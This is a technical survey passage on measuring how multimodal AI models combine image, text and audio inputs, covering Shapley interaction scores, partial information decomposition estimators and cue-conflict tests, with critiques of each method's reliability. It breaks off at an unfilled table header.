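InterSHAP was tested on artificial data in which each of two modalities carries a hidden 0 or 1 and the label depends on whether the two differ, so neither modality helps alone. The interaction share was 99.7% for the exact rule and 98.0% for a network trained on the data. When one modality held all the information, the shares were 0.0% and 0.2%. All four values are close to correct. However, the network's interaction share was 38.6% when both modalities carried the same information, and 57.8% when the labels were random. A high value therefore doesn't show that interactions help the model, or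 even that there was anything to learn.

On real data, the interaction share is often small. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) examined four models that predict brain tumour patients' survival from tissue images and gene activity. The interaction made up between 3.0% and 4.8% of the total. One of the models multiplies image features by gene features, which seems to force an interaction, but its share was only 3.7%. The design of the fusion step was therefore a poor guide to what the trained model did. The researchers suggest that separately trained encoders may have made the two streams additive before they were combined.

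Researchers now also use InterSHAP to show that a new training method makes models combine their inputs more. *InfMasking*, for example, reports a rise from 0.25% to 8.91% on the MUTE benchmark. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes higher values as "strong empirical evidence" of complementary interactions. That conclusion requires knowing the sign of the interaction, which the formula discards. Suppose a model scores 0 with neither input and 4 with either input alone. Its interaction share is 33% if it scores 4 with both inputs, when the second adds nothing, and also if it scores 12, when the second adds twice as much as it would alone. *MultiSHAP* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring interactions between individual image patches and words and reporting positive and negative ones separately.

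### Reference inputs that change the prediction

Counterfactual Modality Attribution, which Hasić and colleagues introduced in August 2026, uses the Shapley-Taylor formulas. Its reference is a version of the input edited to change the classifier's prediction, rather than blanks or other people's data.

The method uses two diffusion models to edit the image and the text. These models generate realistic examples by gradually removing noise or filling in masked text. The classifier's scores guide the search towards edits that lower the probability of the original prediction. The method accepts an edited pair if the classifier predicts a different class for it and still does so after slight random changes to the image. It then calculates the log-odds of the original prediction for all four combinations of original and edited image and text, and averages them over the accepted edits. It needs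 only the classifier's scores, not its weights.

The advantage of such references is clearest for the redundant X-ray and report. When blanks are the reference, models that use the two inputs in quite different ways can all score 0, 4, 4 and 4. Suppose instead that the edits turn the X-ray into a normal film and make the report deny the diagnosis, and scores can range from −4 to 4.

| How the model treats contradictory inputs | Neither original | X-ray original | Report original | Both original | X-ray effect | Report effect | Interaction |
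|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the X-ray | −4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the report | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Adds the two | −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The mixed inputs now contain a contradiction, so the scores reveal which input each model follows.

This works only if the search edits both inputs. If an accepted edit changes only the image, the text's main effect and the interaction are zero by definition, even if the model would respond strongly to a different text. The search also treats the modalities unequally, because the classifier's scores guide how text edits are both proposed and selected, but only how image edits are selected.

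### Tests where the right answer is known

Hasić and colleagues compared attribution methods on classifiers after choosing in advance which input would dominate each one. Each example paired a picture of a handwritten digit with a text record containing an unrelated number. One classifier learned to report the digit in the picture, and the other learned to report the number in the text. Each was a small network trained on top of Gemma-3-4B, an open multimodal model. Because the two numbers were independent, a classifier that was usually right had to be using the relevant modality.

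Hasić and colleagues compared their own method with MM-SHAP, InterSHAP and four others. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to it. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by randomly removing inputs, EAGLE searches for image regions that are sufficient or necessary for the output, and MultiViz combines several analyses of single modalities and their interactions. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the correct modality highest. The last two give the AUC for separating predictions that followed a planted shortcut from normal ones.

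| Method | Image-driven classifier | Text-driven classifier | Shortcuts, digits | Shortcuts, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3 | 12.0 | 0.713 | 0.460 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7 | 40.0 | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 | 0.438 | 0.360 |
| EAGLE | 67.7 | 93.7 | 0.808 | 0.995 |
| MultiViz | 57.3 | 100.0 | 0.681 | 0.675 |
| InterSHAP | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

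A method that always named the image would score 100% on the image-driven classifier and 0% on the text-driven one, for an average of 50%. Input×Gradient averages 53%, and MM-SHAP 62.5%. MM-SHAP assigned the text 55.0% of the total for the image-driven classifier and 64.6% for the text-driven one, a change in the right direction but of less than ten points. A text share of 55% from MM-SHAP is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on text.

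For the shortcut tests, the researchers added a marker to a corner of some digit images, a revealing line to some text records and a hospital's label to some chest X-rays. They looked for predictions whose three signed effects differed from the model's usual pattern. At one threshold, their method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But the groups had at most 15 examples each for digits and 10 for X-rays, so an AUC of 1.000 is weaker evidence than it seems.

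The planted shortcuts were also rare, appearing in 2% of the digit examples and 6% of the X-rays. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut may look normal under this method. The chest drain might be such a shortcut, since most of the pneumothorax cases that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested had one.

InterSHAP did practically as well as the new method at naming the modality and detecting shortcuts, but the new method also shows where in the image the shortcut is. The overlap between its edits and the planted mark was 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match, while the best of the other methods reached 0.56 and 0.15. The location helps someone reviewing a suspicious prediction, since knowing only that the image drove the prediction doesn't tell them which part to check.

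The researchers also applied their method to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a photograph, a written description and five possible answers. The text's average share rose from 29.8% for the shortest third of the descriptions to 52.7% for the longest third, while the image's fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. The interaction accounted for 28–38%. The model plausibly uses the text more when there is more of it, but nobody knows the true shares for these cases. The search also has more sentences to edit in longer descriptions, which could by itself raise the text's share.

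The team that developed the method ran all of these tests, mostly on small classifiers with simple tasks or planted shortcuts. Generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, or about 12 to 20 hours for a thousand inputs. Hasić and colleagues recommend the method for offline audits.

### What the scores depend on

The choice of reference can change the result severalfold. For one of their brain-tumour models, Swift and colleagues measured an interaction share of 3.03% when they replaced a missing modality with its average features and 3.51% when they used another patient's features. The share was 12.13% when they used zeros. They attribute the increase to inputs unlike those in the model's training data, and warn that high interaction shares in other studies may have the same cause.

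Realistic replacements still produce unrealistic pairs, and both $v(I)$ and $v(T)$ are computed from such pairs. With 500 examples, EMAP evaluates 250,000 pairs, of which only 500 are real, and finds the additive model closest to the original model across all of them. Hasić and colleagues likewise score their mixed inputs without checking that the original and edited parts make sense together. A large interaction may therefore result from how the model handles a strange input, and be poor evidence of how it combines normal ones.

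The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. In the first example, log-odds of −2, 1, 0 and 4 gave an interaction of +1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.98, and the same formula gives 0.98 − 0.73 − 0.50 + 0.12 = −0.13. The sign changes because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the second input can add little once the first has raised the probability. Wenderoth and colleagues use probabilities and Hasić and colleagues use log-odds, so their interaction shares are not directly comparable.

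Absolute values hide the direction of the image and text effects as well as the sign of the interaction. For the invented patient in the first section, whose tube and report moved the log-odds by 6 in opposite directions, the image and the text would each get a share of 50%, just as they would if both had moved the log-odds in the same direction. The global version of InterSHAP has the opposite problem because it averages the signed effects before taking absolute values. If the image raises the score by 3 for half the patients and lowers it by 3 for the rest, its main effect averages to zero.

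MM-SHAP is also sensitive to the number of tokens. Suppose no token has any effect, but each estimated Shapley value is off by about 0.05 because the method samples only some combinations of tokens. The absolute errors total 0.8 for 16 image patches and 2 for 40 words, so the text's share appears to be 71%. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this imbalance by cutting the image into more patches when the text is longer. Methods that treat each modality as a single player avoid the imbalance.

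### When the answer needs both inputs

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model*. They argue that dividing the credit between a picture and a question about it doesn't reveal which modality the model prefers, because the model can't answer without both.

The objection holds for Shapley shares. If a model scores 4 with both inputs and 0 otherwise, each input gets a Shapley value of 2. Any model that needs both inputs will get an even split, including one that would follow a caption over the picture when they conflict. For the same scores, the Shapley-Taylor main effects are both 0 and the interaction is 4. A main effect appears only if one input changes the score without the other. A large main effect for the question, for example, would suggest that the model is answering from the wording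 alone. Separating the interaction therefore answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show which input the model would follow in a conflict.

The objection is also weaker when the text is evidence rather than a question. For example, an X-ray and a report can each support a diagnosis, and an investigator can treat them as the players while keeping the question fixed. When the text contains both a question and evidence, it makes sense to separate them, because replacing the whole text removes the task along with the evidence.

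Like Hasić and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank don't assume that a model must rely equally on both modalities. Their scores are most useful for comparisons, such as between two models on the same examples or between one prediction and the model's usual pattern. A text share of 60% on its own doesn't mean that the model relies more on text than on images.

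## Measuring redundant, unique and synergistic information

Shapley values and interaction effects describe how a model's score changes when an investigator replaces its inputs. An investigator can also compare inputs by measuring how well each one predicts the answer across a whole dataset.

### Mutual information

The uncertainty about an answer $Y$ before anyone sees the inputs is its entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, in bits. A diagnosis that is positive in half of all patients has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between an input $X$ and the answer is the average amount by which knowing $X$ reduces this uncertainty:

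$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose a report agrees with the diagnosis nine times in ten, whether the diagnosis is positive or negative. Reading it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information. A report that was always right would carry 1 bit, and an unrelated one would carry none.

The X-ray might also carry 0.53 bits, but these two figures don't show whether the report repeats what is in the X-ray or adds to it. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates these possibilities by dividing the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about $Y$ into four nonnegative parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either source, unique information $U_1$ or $U_2$ from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ only from the two together.

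### Three equations, four unknowns

Three equations link the parts to mutual information:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

These three equations don't determine the four parts, because they still hold if we raise $R$ and $S$ by 0.1 and lower $U_1$ and $U_2$ by 0.1. The data don't fix redundancy or synergy individually, only the difference between them, $R - S = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y)$.

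The equations are still enough in some simple cases, because no part can be negative. Suppose the answer and the two sources are each a single bit, with 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Rule | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources equal the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only $X_1$ equals the answer; $X_2$ is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
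| The answer is 1 if the sources differ (exclusive-or) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When both sources are identical to the answer, the second adds nothing to the first, so $U_2$ and $S$ are zero and the whole bit is redundant. When the answer is the exclusive-or of the two sources, knowing either source alone leaves both answers equally likely, so the whole bit is synergistic.

Now let the answer be 1 only if two independent sources are both 1. Each source carries 0.31 bits and the pair carries 0.81, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19, but redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.31. If we assume that independent sources cannot be redundant, then $R = 0$ and each source has 0.31 bits of unique information.

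Most of the studies of large models use a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. It considers every possible distribution $Q$ that keeps each source's relation to the answer but may change how the sources relate to each other. Let $M$ be the smallest joint information among them. Then

$$M = \min_Q I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y), \qquad S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - M,$$
$$U_1 = M - I(X_2;Y), \qquad U_2 = M - I(X_1;Y), \qquad R = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - M.$$

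In the example, the minimum occurs when the two sources are always equal. Then $M$ is 0.31, so redundancy is 0.31, synergy is 0.50 and neither source has any unique information.

A simpler rule sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$, but it can assign redundancy to sources that have nothing in common. Suppose a full diagnosis consists of a side, which only the X-ray shows, and a cause, which only the report gives, each worth 1 bit. The simpler rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, while the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues gives 1 bit of unique information to each source.

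### The true label or the model's answer

The same calculation can describe the data or the model, depending on what $Y$ stands for. Suppose a model given the exclusive-or data ignores the picture and copies the text. The calculation gives 1 bit of synergy if $Y$ is the true label, which correctly describes the task, and 1 bit of information unique to the text if $Y$ is the model's answer, which correctly describes the model. If the sources are a model's internal states and $Y$ is the true label, the parts describe what the model encodes about the right answer, whether or not it uses that information.

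### Estimating the parts for a large model

The one-bit examples require only a small table of probabilities. A model's image and text embeddings (the vectors it computes from its inputs) have thousands of dimensions, so the parts must be estimated. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) used BATCH, an estimator that Liang and colleagues published in 2023. The paper took the model's own answer as $Y$ and used only multiple-choice questions, because BATCH needs a fixed set of answers.

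The estimator averages the embeddings of each image and each text. Two small networks turn these averages, together with a candidate answer, into new vectors. Within a batch of 256 examples, the product of an image's vector and a text's vector determines how much weight that pair receives for that answer. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm rescales the resulting table of weights until each source has its original relation to the answer. Training then adjusts the networks to minimize the joint information, and the result is the estimate of $M$. If training stops short of the true minimum, $M$ is too high, which makes synergy and redundancy too low and both unique parts too high.

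The calculation also needs the model's predictions from each modality alone. Xiu and colleagues obtained them by replacing the other modality's embeddings with random noise that has the same mean and spread in every dimension. This choice affects what counts as redundant or unique. Suppose an X-ray and its report always agree, and a model uses only the X-ray. The report still predicts the model's answer perfectly, so a decomposition computed from the data alone would find 1 bit of redundancy. With noise in place of the X-ray, the model cannot answer, so the estimate would be 1 bit unique to the X-ray. Using noise brings the measure closer to what the model relies on, but the result then depends on how the model handles noise, as it would with any other reference input.

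When the text includes the question, replacing the text with noise removes the question too, so the image alone carries almost no information about the model's answer. By the first equation, redundancy and image-unique information must then both be close to zero. Text-unique information becomes $I(\text{text};Y)$, and synergy becomes what the image adds once the text is there. Xiu and colleagues found that redundancy and image-unique information were consistently small, although redundancy was noticeable on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a photograph. For most of their results, the disagreement about how to define redundancy therefore matters little, because the four parts reduce to a comparison of the model's answers with and without the image.

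### A profile of 26 models

Xiu and colleagues applied the method to 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. Synergy made up a large share of the information on MMBench and POPE. Text-unique information was more prominent on Reefknot, which tests relations between objects, and on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models, where 1 means two measures put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

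| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The last column, which the paper cites as validation, shows that synergy tracks a simple removal test. But when the image alone carries little information, synergy essentially compares answers with and without the image, so the agreement is not very surprising. The correlation with accuracy may also be partly due to formatting. An answer counted as correct only if its first token was the right option letter, and a uniform guess replaced any prediction that gave the listed options too little weight. A model that did not follow the format would therefore score low on both accuracy and information.

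The Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families fairly consistently had more synergy, while Gemma3 and Cambrian had more text-unique information. On MMBench, synergy was 1.11 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. On PMC-VQA, text-unique information was 0.67 bits for the Qwen model and 1.86 for the Gemma model, close to the 2-bit maximum for four options. The Gemma model evidently answered medical questions confidently even when the image was only noise. Individual models don't always fit their family's pattern. Cambrian-34B had 0.70 bits of text-unique information on PMC-VQA, less than the 0.89 bits of Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

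The researchers also repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5 and measured redundant, unique and synergistic information as it progressed. Synergy and text-unique information stayed low while only the connector between the image encoder and the language model was learning, then rose when the language model began to train on questions about images. Synergy grew more in the 7-billion-parameter version, and text-unique information grew more in the 13-billion-parameter version.

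### Keeping the question fixed

In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the missing question by keeping the question in place and decomposing only the evidence. For models that take video, sound and text, they decomposed $I(Y; V, A \mid T)$, the information that the video $V$ and the audio $A$ carry about the model's answer $Y$ given the text $T$. They also used BATCH and replaced one stream at a time with noise.

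The test questions came from MUSIC-AVQA, a benchmark about videos of musical performances. The table compares questions meant to require both picture and sound with questions mainly about the sound. The middle columns are in bits. Redundancy never exceeded 0.005 bits.

| Model | Questions | Unique to video | Unique to audio | Synergy | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
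| VITA-1.5 7B | Both | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| | Sound | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 51.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Both | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| | Sound | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 48.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| | Sound | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 55.2 | 42.1 |

Synergy was only 10–13% of the total even on questions meant to require both streams. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models do little to integrate picture and sound and rely more on the picture. Shuffling the videos across examples lowered accuracy much more than shuffling the sound. But removing the audio lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points on these questions, so many of them may be answerable from the picture alone, and the low synergy may be partly due to the benchmark.

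The table also shows that information about the model's answer is different from information about the right answer. VITA-1.5 has almost the same amount of audio-unique information on both sets of questions (0.60 and 0.59 bits), but removing the audio lowers its score by 1.6 points on one set and 26.2 on the other.

Fang and colleagues also ran the image-and-text version on 20 models and six benchmarks, and found broadly the same patterns as Xiu and colleagues. Because the two groups used nearly the same procedure, their agreement is evidence that the patterns are repeatable, but it doesn't test whether the estimator is accurate.

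### Layer by layer

Xiu and colleagues traced where in the network each type of information arises by applying the model's final output layer to the internal states of earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, text-unique information built up through the later layers and dropped at the last one, where synergy rose sharply. InternVL3-2B didn't show the final drop. They left out two larger models because the logit lens gave no meaningful predictions for their intermediate layers.

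Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, reached a very different conclusion about LLaVA-1.5-7B. On six types of question from GQA, they found that language-unique information made up 18.05 of 22.28 bits at the last layer, averaged over the tasks. Vision-unique information was 1.40 bits and synergy 1.28. (Their abstract puts synergy below 2% of the total, but these figures make it about 6%.)

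Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of sources. Xiu and colleagues used the image and text embeddings that enter the language model, while Wu and colleagues used the internal states at the image and question positions of each layer. By the last layer, the question positions may hold content from the image, which the method counts as language. Wu and colleagues interpret their result this way, saying that the model has translated visual evidence into language.

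Their test of that interpretation is unconvincing. They blocked the attention paths from image to question positions throughout LLaVA-1.6-7B, which should have kept visual content out of the question positions. But language-unique information rose by 3.8% to 9.5% on three tasks and fell by at most 3.3% on the others. They attribute the increases to compensation by the model. The results would also make sense if little of the language-unique information had come from the image through those paths.

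The estimates themselves are also open to doubt. Wu and colleagues compress the internal states, use a network to reshape them into an approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and calculate information from the correlations. The main text gives the target as the task label, a discrete answer that would need about four million equally likely values to carry 22 bits. The appendix instead gives it as the model's score for the correct answer, which is continuous and has no such limit. They also define redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' information, which should leave at least one unique part at zero, yet for one task they report 15.40 bits unique to language and 5.31 unique to vision. They advise caution about the absolute values and trust the relative order of the parts more.

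### Turning the parts into percentages

A single percentage for each modality is easier to report than four parts. In November 2025, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, proposed dividing each modality's unique information by the total unique information:

$$C_i = \frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

The estimator groups a model's text, image and output embeddings into clusters to make each a discrete variable, so the target is the model's clustered output. It then calculates the redundant, unique and synergistic parts by repeated rescaling, without training another network. In the paper's own tests on one-bit rules like those above, the estimates matched the expected values.

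Dividing each modality's unique information by the sum of the two unique parts gives a percentage split that ignores redundancy and synergy. If the two modalities are copies of each other, or the output is their exclusive-or, both unique parts are zero and the formula gives 0/0. If the unique parts are 0.01 and 0.03 bits and the other 0.96 bits are synergy, the formula gives a split of 25% to 75%, based on 4% of the information.

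The text's share ranged from 48.6% to 65.2% across four models and five benchmarks. On the VQA benchmark, it was 53.6% for PaliGemma2-3B, 55.5% for BLIP, 59.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 60.9% for SmolVLM-500M. In another test, adding noise to the images raised the image's average share from 42.6% to 44.9%. Amit and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to the altered input, but it is hard to interpret the share as the image's contribution to the answer if it rises when the image gets worse.

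Several of these studies measure LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their results disagree. Amit and colleagues attribute a 57.9% share to text on GQA, while the same formula applied to Wu and colleagues' averages gives 93%. Xiu and colleagues found that synergy, which the formula leaves out, was the model's largest component by the end of training. The studies use different sources, targets, questions and estimators, so none of these figures can be taken as the model's reliance on text.

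### Using similarity instead of distributions

*GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the main directions of the image tokens and of the text tokens in the model's internal states, without fitting a probability distribution to those states. It treats closely aligned directions as shared, and image directions at right angles to the main text directions as unique to the image, and vice versa for text. Some earlier measures used the rank of a matrix of internal states, which is the number of independent directions the states occupy, but rank doesn't separate shared directions from those that belong to only one modality.

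The method then measures how much the last input token's state carries about the correct answer along each set of directions. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities between examples, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, and uses

$$h(K) = -\log \operatorname{tr}(K^2), \qquad I_2 = h(K_Z) + h(K_Y) - h(K_{ZY}).$$

The quantity $h$ is 0 if all the examples are alike and $\log n$ if $n$ examples have nothing in common. The table $K_Z$ compares the internal states, the table $K_Y$ compares the answers, and $K_{ZY}$ combines the two. To measure synergy, the method uses only the directions outside the main image and text directions. It subtracts the information found there with mismatched images from the information found there with the correct images.

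These quantities share their names with the parts of PID, but they don't have to satisfy the three equations, and the synergy can be negative. Because the target is the correct answer, they describe what a model encodes. Across 22 models and 14 benchmarks, the researchers found that when questions required the picture, image-unique components were stronger for correct answers than for wrong ones. Amplifying those components while the models ran raised accuracy by an average of 7.63% (relative). This is evidence that these components can influence the output, but it doesn't measure how much the unmodified models relied on them.

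### From a dataset to one prediction

The parts of a PID are averages over many examples. To get values for individual examples, Fang and colleagues kept the terms that BATCH averages, but they warn that these are not true PID parts and use them only for ranking. When they used the rankings to give extra weight to examples where Qwen2.5-VL-7B seemed to combine image and text too little, fine-tuning raised its MMStar accuracy to 64.3%, against 62.0% with equal weights. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of Gemma3-12B from 56.2% to 54.3%.

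Single-example values can exceed what is possible for a true decomposition. For one Reefknot question with four options, Xiu and colleagues report 0.57 bits unique to the image and 1.87 bits unique to the text for Gemma3-4B. These total 2.44 bits, but a choice among four options has at most 2 bits of entropy. With noise in place of the question, the model gave each option a probability of 0.25, so the image alone did not favor any answer. The 0.57 bits probably arise because a uniform guess differs from the model's average distribution of answers.

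Another example from Xiu and colleagues asks which state a map shows. Gemma3-4B strongly favours Vermont when noise replaces the map, but correctly answers Massachusetts when given the map. The decomposition gives a large text-unique part and no synergy, and Xiu and colleagues suggest that the map overrode a mistaken guess from the text. The text-unique part measures how strongly the text alone favoured Vermont, even though the map changed the answer.

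## Giving the model inputs that contradict each other

A cue-conflict test gives the model inputs that support different answers and checks which answer it gives. The conflict is necessary because when two inputs support the same answer, the answer doesn't show which of them the model used. If a photograph shows a red car and the accompanying text describes a blue one, a model that answers "blue" has followed the text.

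### Shape against texture

A test of image classifiers published by Geirhos and colleagues in 2019 made this design widely known. Its two streams, shape and texture, were both visual. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin. A classifier that answers "keyboard" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. The set has 1,280 images in 16 categories, but 80 of the images take their shape and texture from the same category, so they don't conflict. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. It was 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

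*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models that combine an image encoder with a language model on the same images. Their shape bias averaged 61.6% (range 52.9% to 73.8%) when they chose from a list of the categories, and 63.9% when they wrote short captions. These models followed shape much more often than ResNet-50 but much less often than people.

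Most of the gap in shape bias between these models and ResNet-50 seems to come from the image encoder rather than the language model, although the researchers conclude that combining vision with language changes which visual cues a model uses. Many of the models use a version of CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and one version of CLIP has a shape bias of about 60% without any language model attached. When eleven models were compared with their own encoders, shape bias was higher than the encoder's in five and lower in six. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) is consistent with this explanation, reporting that image models trained with guidance from language rely less on texture and more on shape.

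The language model still has some influence over the choice. Gavrikov and colleagues moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. Both cues must therefore have reached the language model, and the shape bias measured with any one prompt depends partly on that prompt.

The images are a weak point of the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that style transfer often destroys one of the cues. One of their examples is the keyboard under the elephant skin, whose shape nobody can make out. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in the original images and 0.29 for the textures.

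Kim and colleagues also object to the scoring. The usual procedure considers only the test's own categories, even if the classifier's first choice was outside them. When they counted first choices among all labels, a large group of convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) identified the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape bias computed from these averages would be 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images. The researchers built a new set from categories with easily recognisable shapes or textures, and they score each cue separately by how high the correct label ranks among all labels.

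### Modality preference and its controls

Modality preference applies the same idea to whole modalities. It is the share of conflicts in which a model follows a given modality. Suppose a model answers 100 questions for which the picture and the text support different answers. It follows the text 60 times, follows the picture 30 times and gives some other answer 10 times. Most studies leave out the undecided cases:

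$$\text{text share} = \frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{text}} + n_{\text{image}}} = \frac{60}{60+30} = 67\%$$

The same model followed the text in 60% of all conflicts, so the result depends on which denominator a study uses. A preference score also needs the raw counts beside it, because it doesn't show how often the model follows either input. A model that follows the text 6 times, the picture 3 times and neither 91 times also has a text share of 67%, though it hardly responds to either input. Kim and colleagues make the same point about shape bias, which is the same for a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that identifies 80% and 20%.

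A conflict also shows a preference only if the model could have answered from either input alone. Suppose the model in the example can read the picture in only 60 of the 100 cases. In those 60, it follows the text 30 times and the picture 30 times. In the other 40, it follows the text 30 times and gives some other answer 10 times. The totals are still 60, 30 and 10, but the model follows the text only half the time when it can read the picture, so its apparent preference for text comes entirely from the cases where it can't.

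The remedy is to test each input separately first and keep only the items where the model gives the answer that each input supports. Items can still pass by chance, since a model that guesses on a two-choice question will pass each of the two tests half the time. Items that pass may also be much easier to answer from one input than from the other, since a sentence can state an answer that a picture only implies.

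### Images against text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They paired each question with text that supported the right answer, text that supported a wrong answer, or an irrelevant passage. GPT-4o wrote the first two kinds, and the irrelevant passages came from Wikipedia. In the web-page task, the model had to name the brand behind a site. The text was the page's code, and the misleading version contained another brand's name. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

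The researchers calculated the text share from questions that a model answered differently when given the picture alone and the text alone. This ensures that the two inputs conflicted for that model, but it doesn't remove questions where the model misread the picture. The table gives the text share, in per cent, when the text supported a wrong answer.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
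|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |

Deng and colleagues describe the pattern as "blind faith in text". That fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose accuracy on photographs fell from 79% to 29% when it received the wrong text, but not Claude Sonnet, which followed the picture in about nine of ten decided cases on photographs and was no less accurate with the wrong text than without it. The researchers also count high text shares for correct text as part of the pattern, but a model that switches from its own reading of the picture to a correct description has usually improved its answer.

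Difficulty probably explains part of the variation between tasks. Across the four tasks, the less accurate GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet each were without added text, the more often they followed the text when it was added. Both were least accurate on mathematics (59% and 56%) and followed the text most often on it. The test included pictures the models misread, so some of these cases are probably like the 40 unreadable ones in the example above. The researchers' analysis of certainty supports this. They measured how much probability a model gave to its answer from each input alone, and found that models tended to follow the text when they were sure of the text and unsure of the picture, and to follow the picture in the opposite case. When a model was unsure of both, it often gave an answer that matched neither.

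Model size and input order also affected the text share. On photographs, LLaVA-NeXT's text share fell from 85.5% with 7 billion parameters to 67.6% with 34 billion. Placing the text before the image raised Phi-3.5's text share. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image rather than on the text lowered its average text share only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Training worked much better than instructions. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some of which contained correct, wrong or irrelevant text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 71% of the photograph questions correctly when given wrong text, up from 29%. Its accuracy without added text fell by only two points.

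Zhang and colleagues, who objected to using Shapley shares to measure preference, built a test with stricter controls. It has 2,000 questions in eight categories, such as counting, colour and sport. Each question comes with a photograph and a text that describes the same scene but contradicts the photograph on the point in question. The researchers kept a question only if several screening models could answer it from the photograph alone and from the text alone, and people then checked the conflicts. All the models in the study later scored above 95% with either input alone. The researchers gave each model every question twice, reversing the order of the two possible answers. If a model's choice depended on the order, they counted it as following neither input.

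| Model | Followed image (%) | Followed text (%) | Text share of decided cases (%) |
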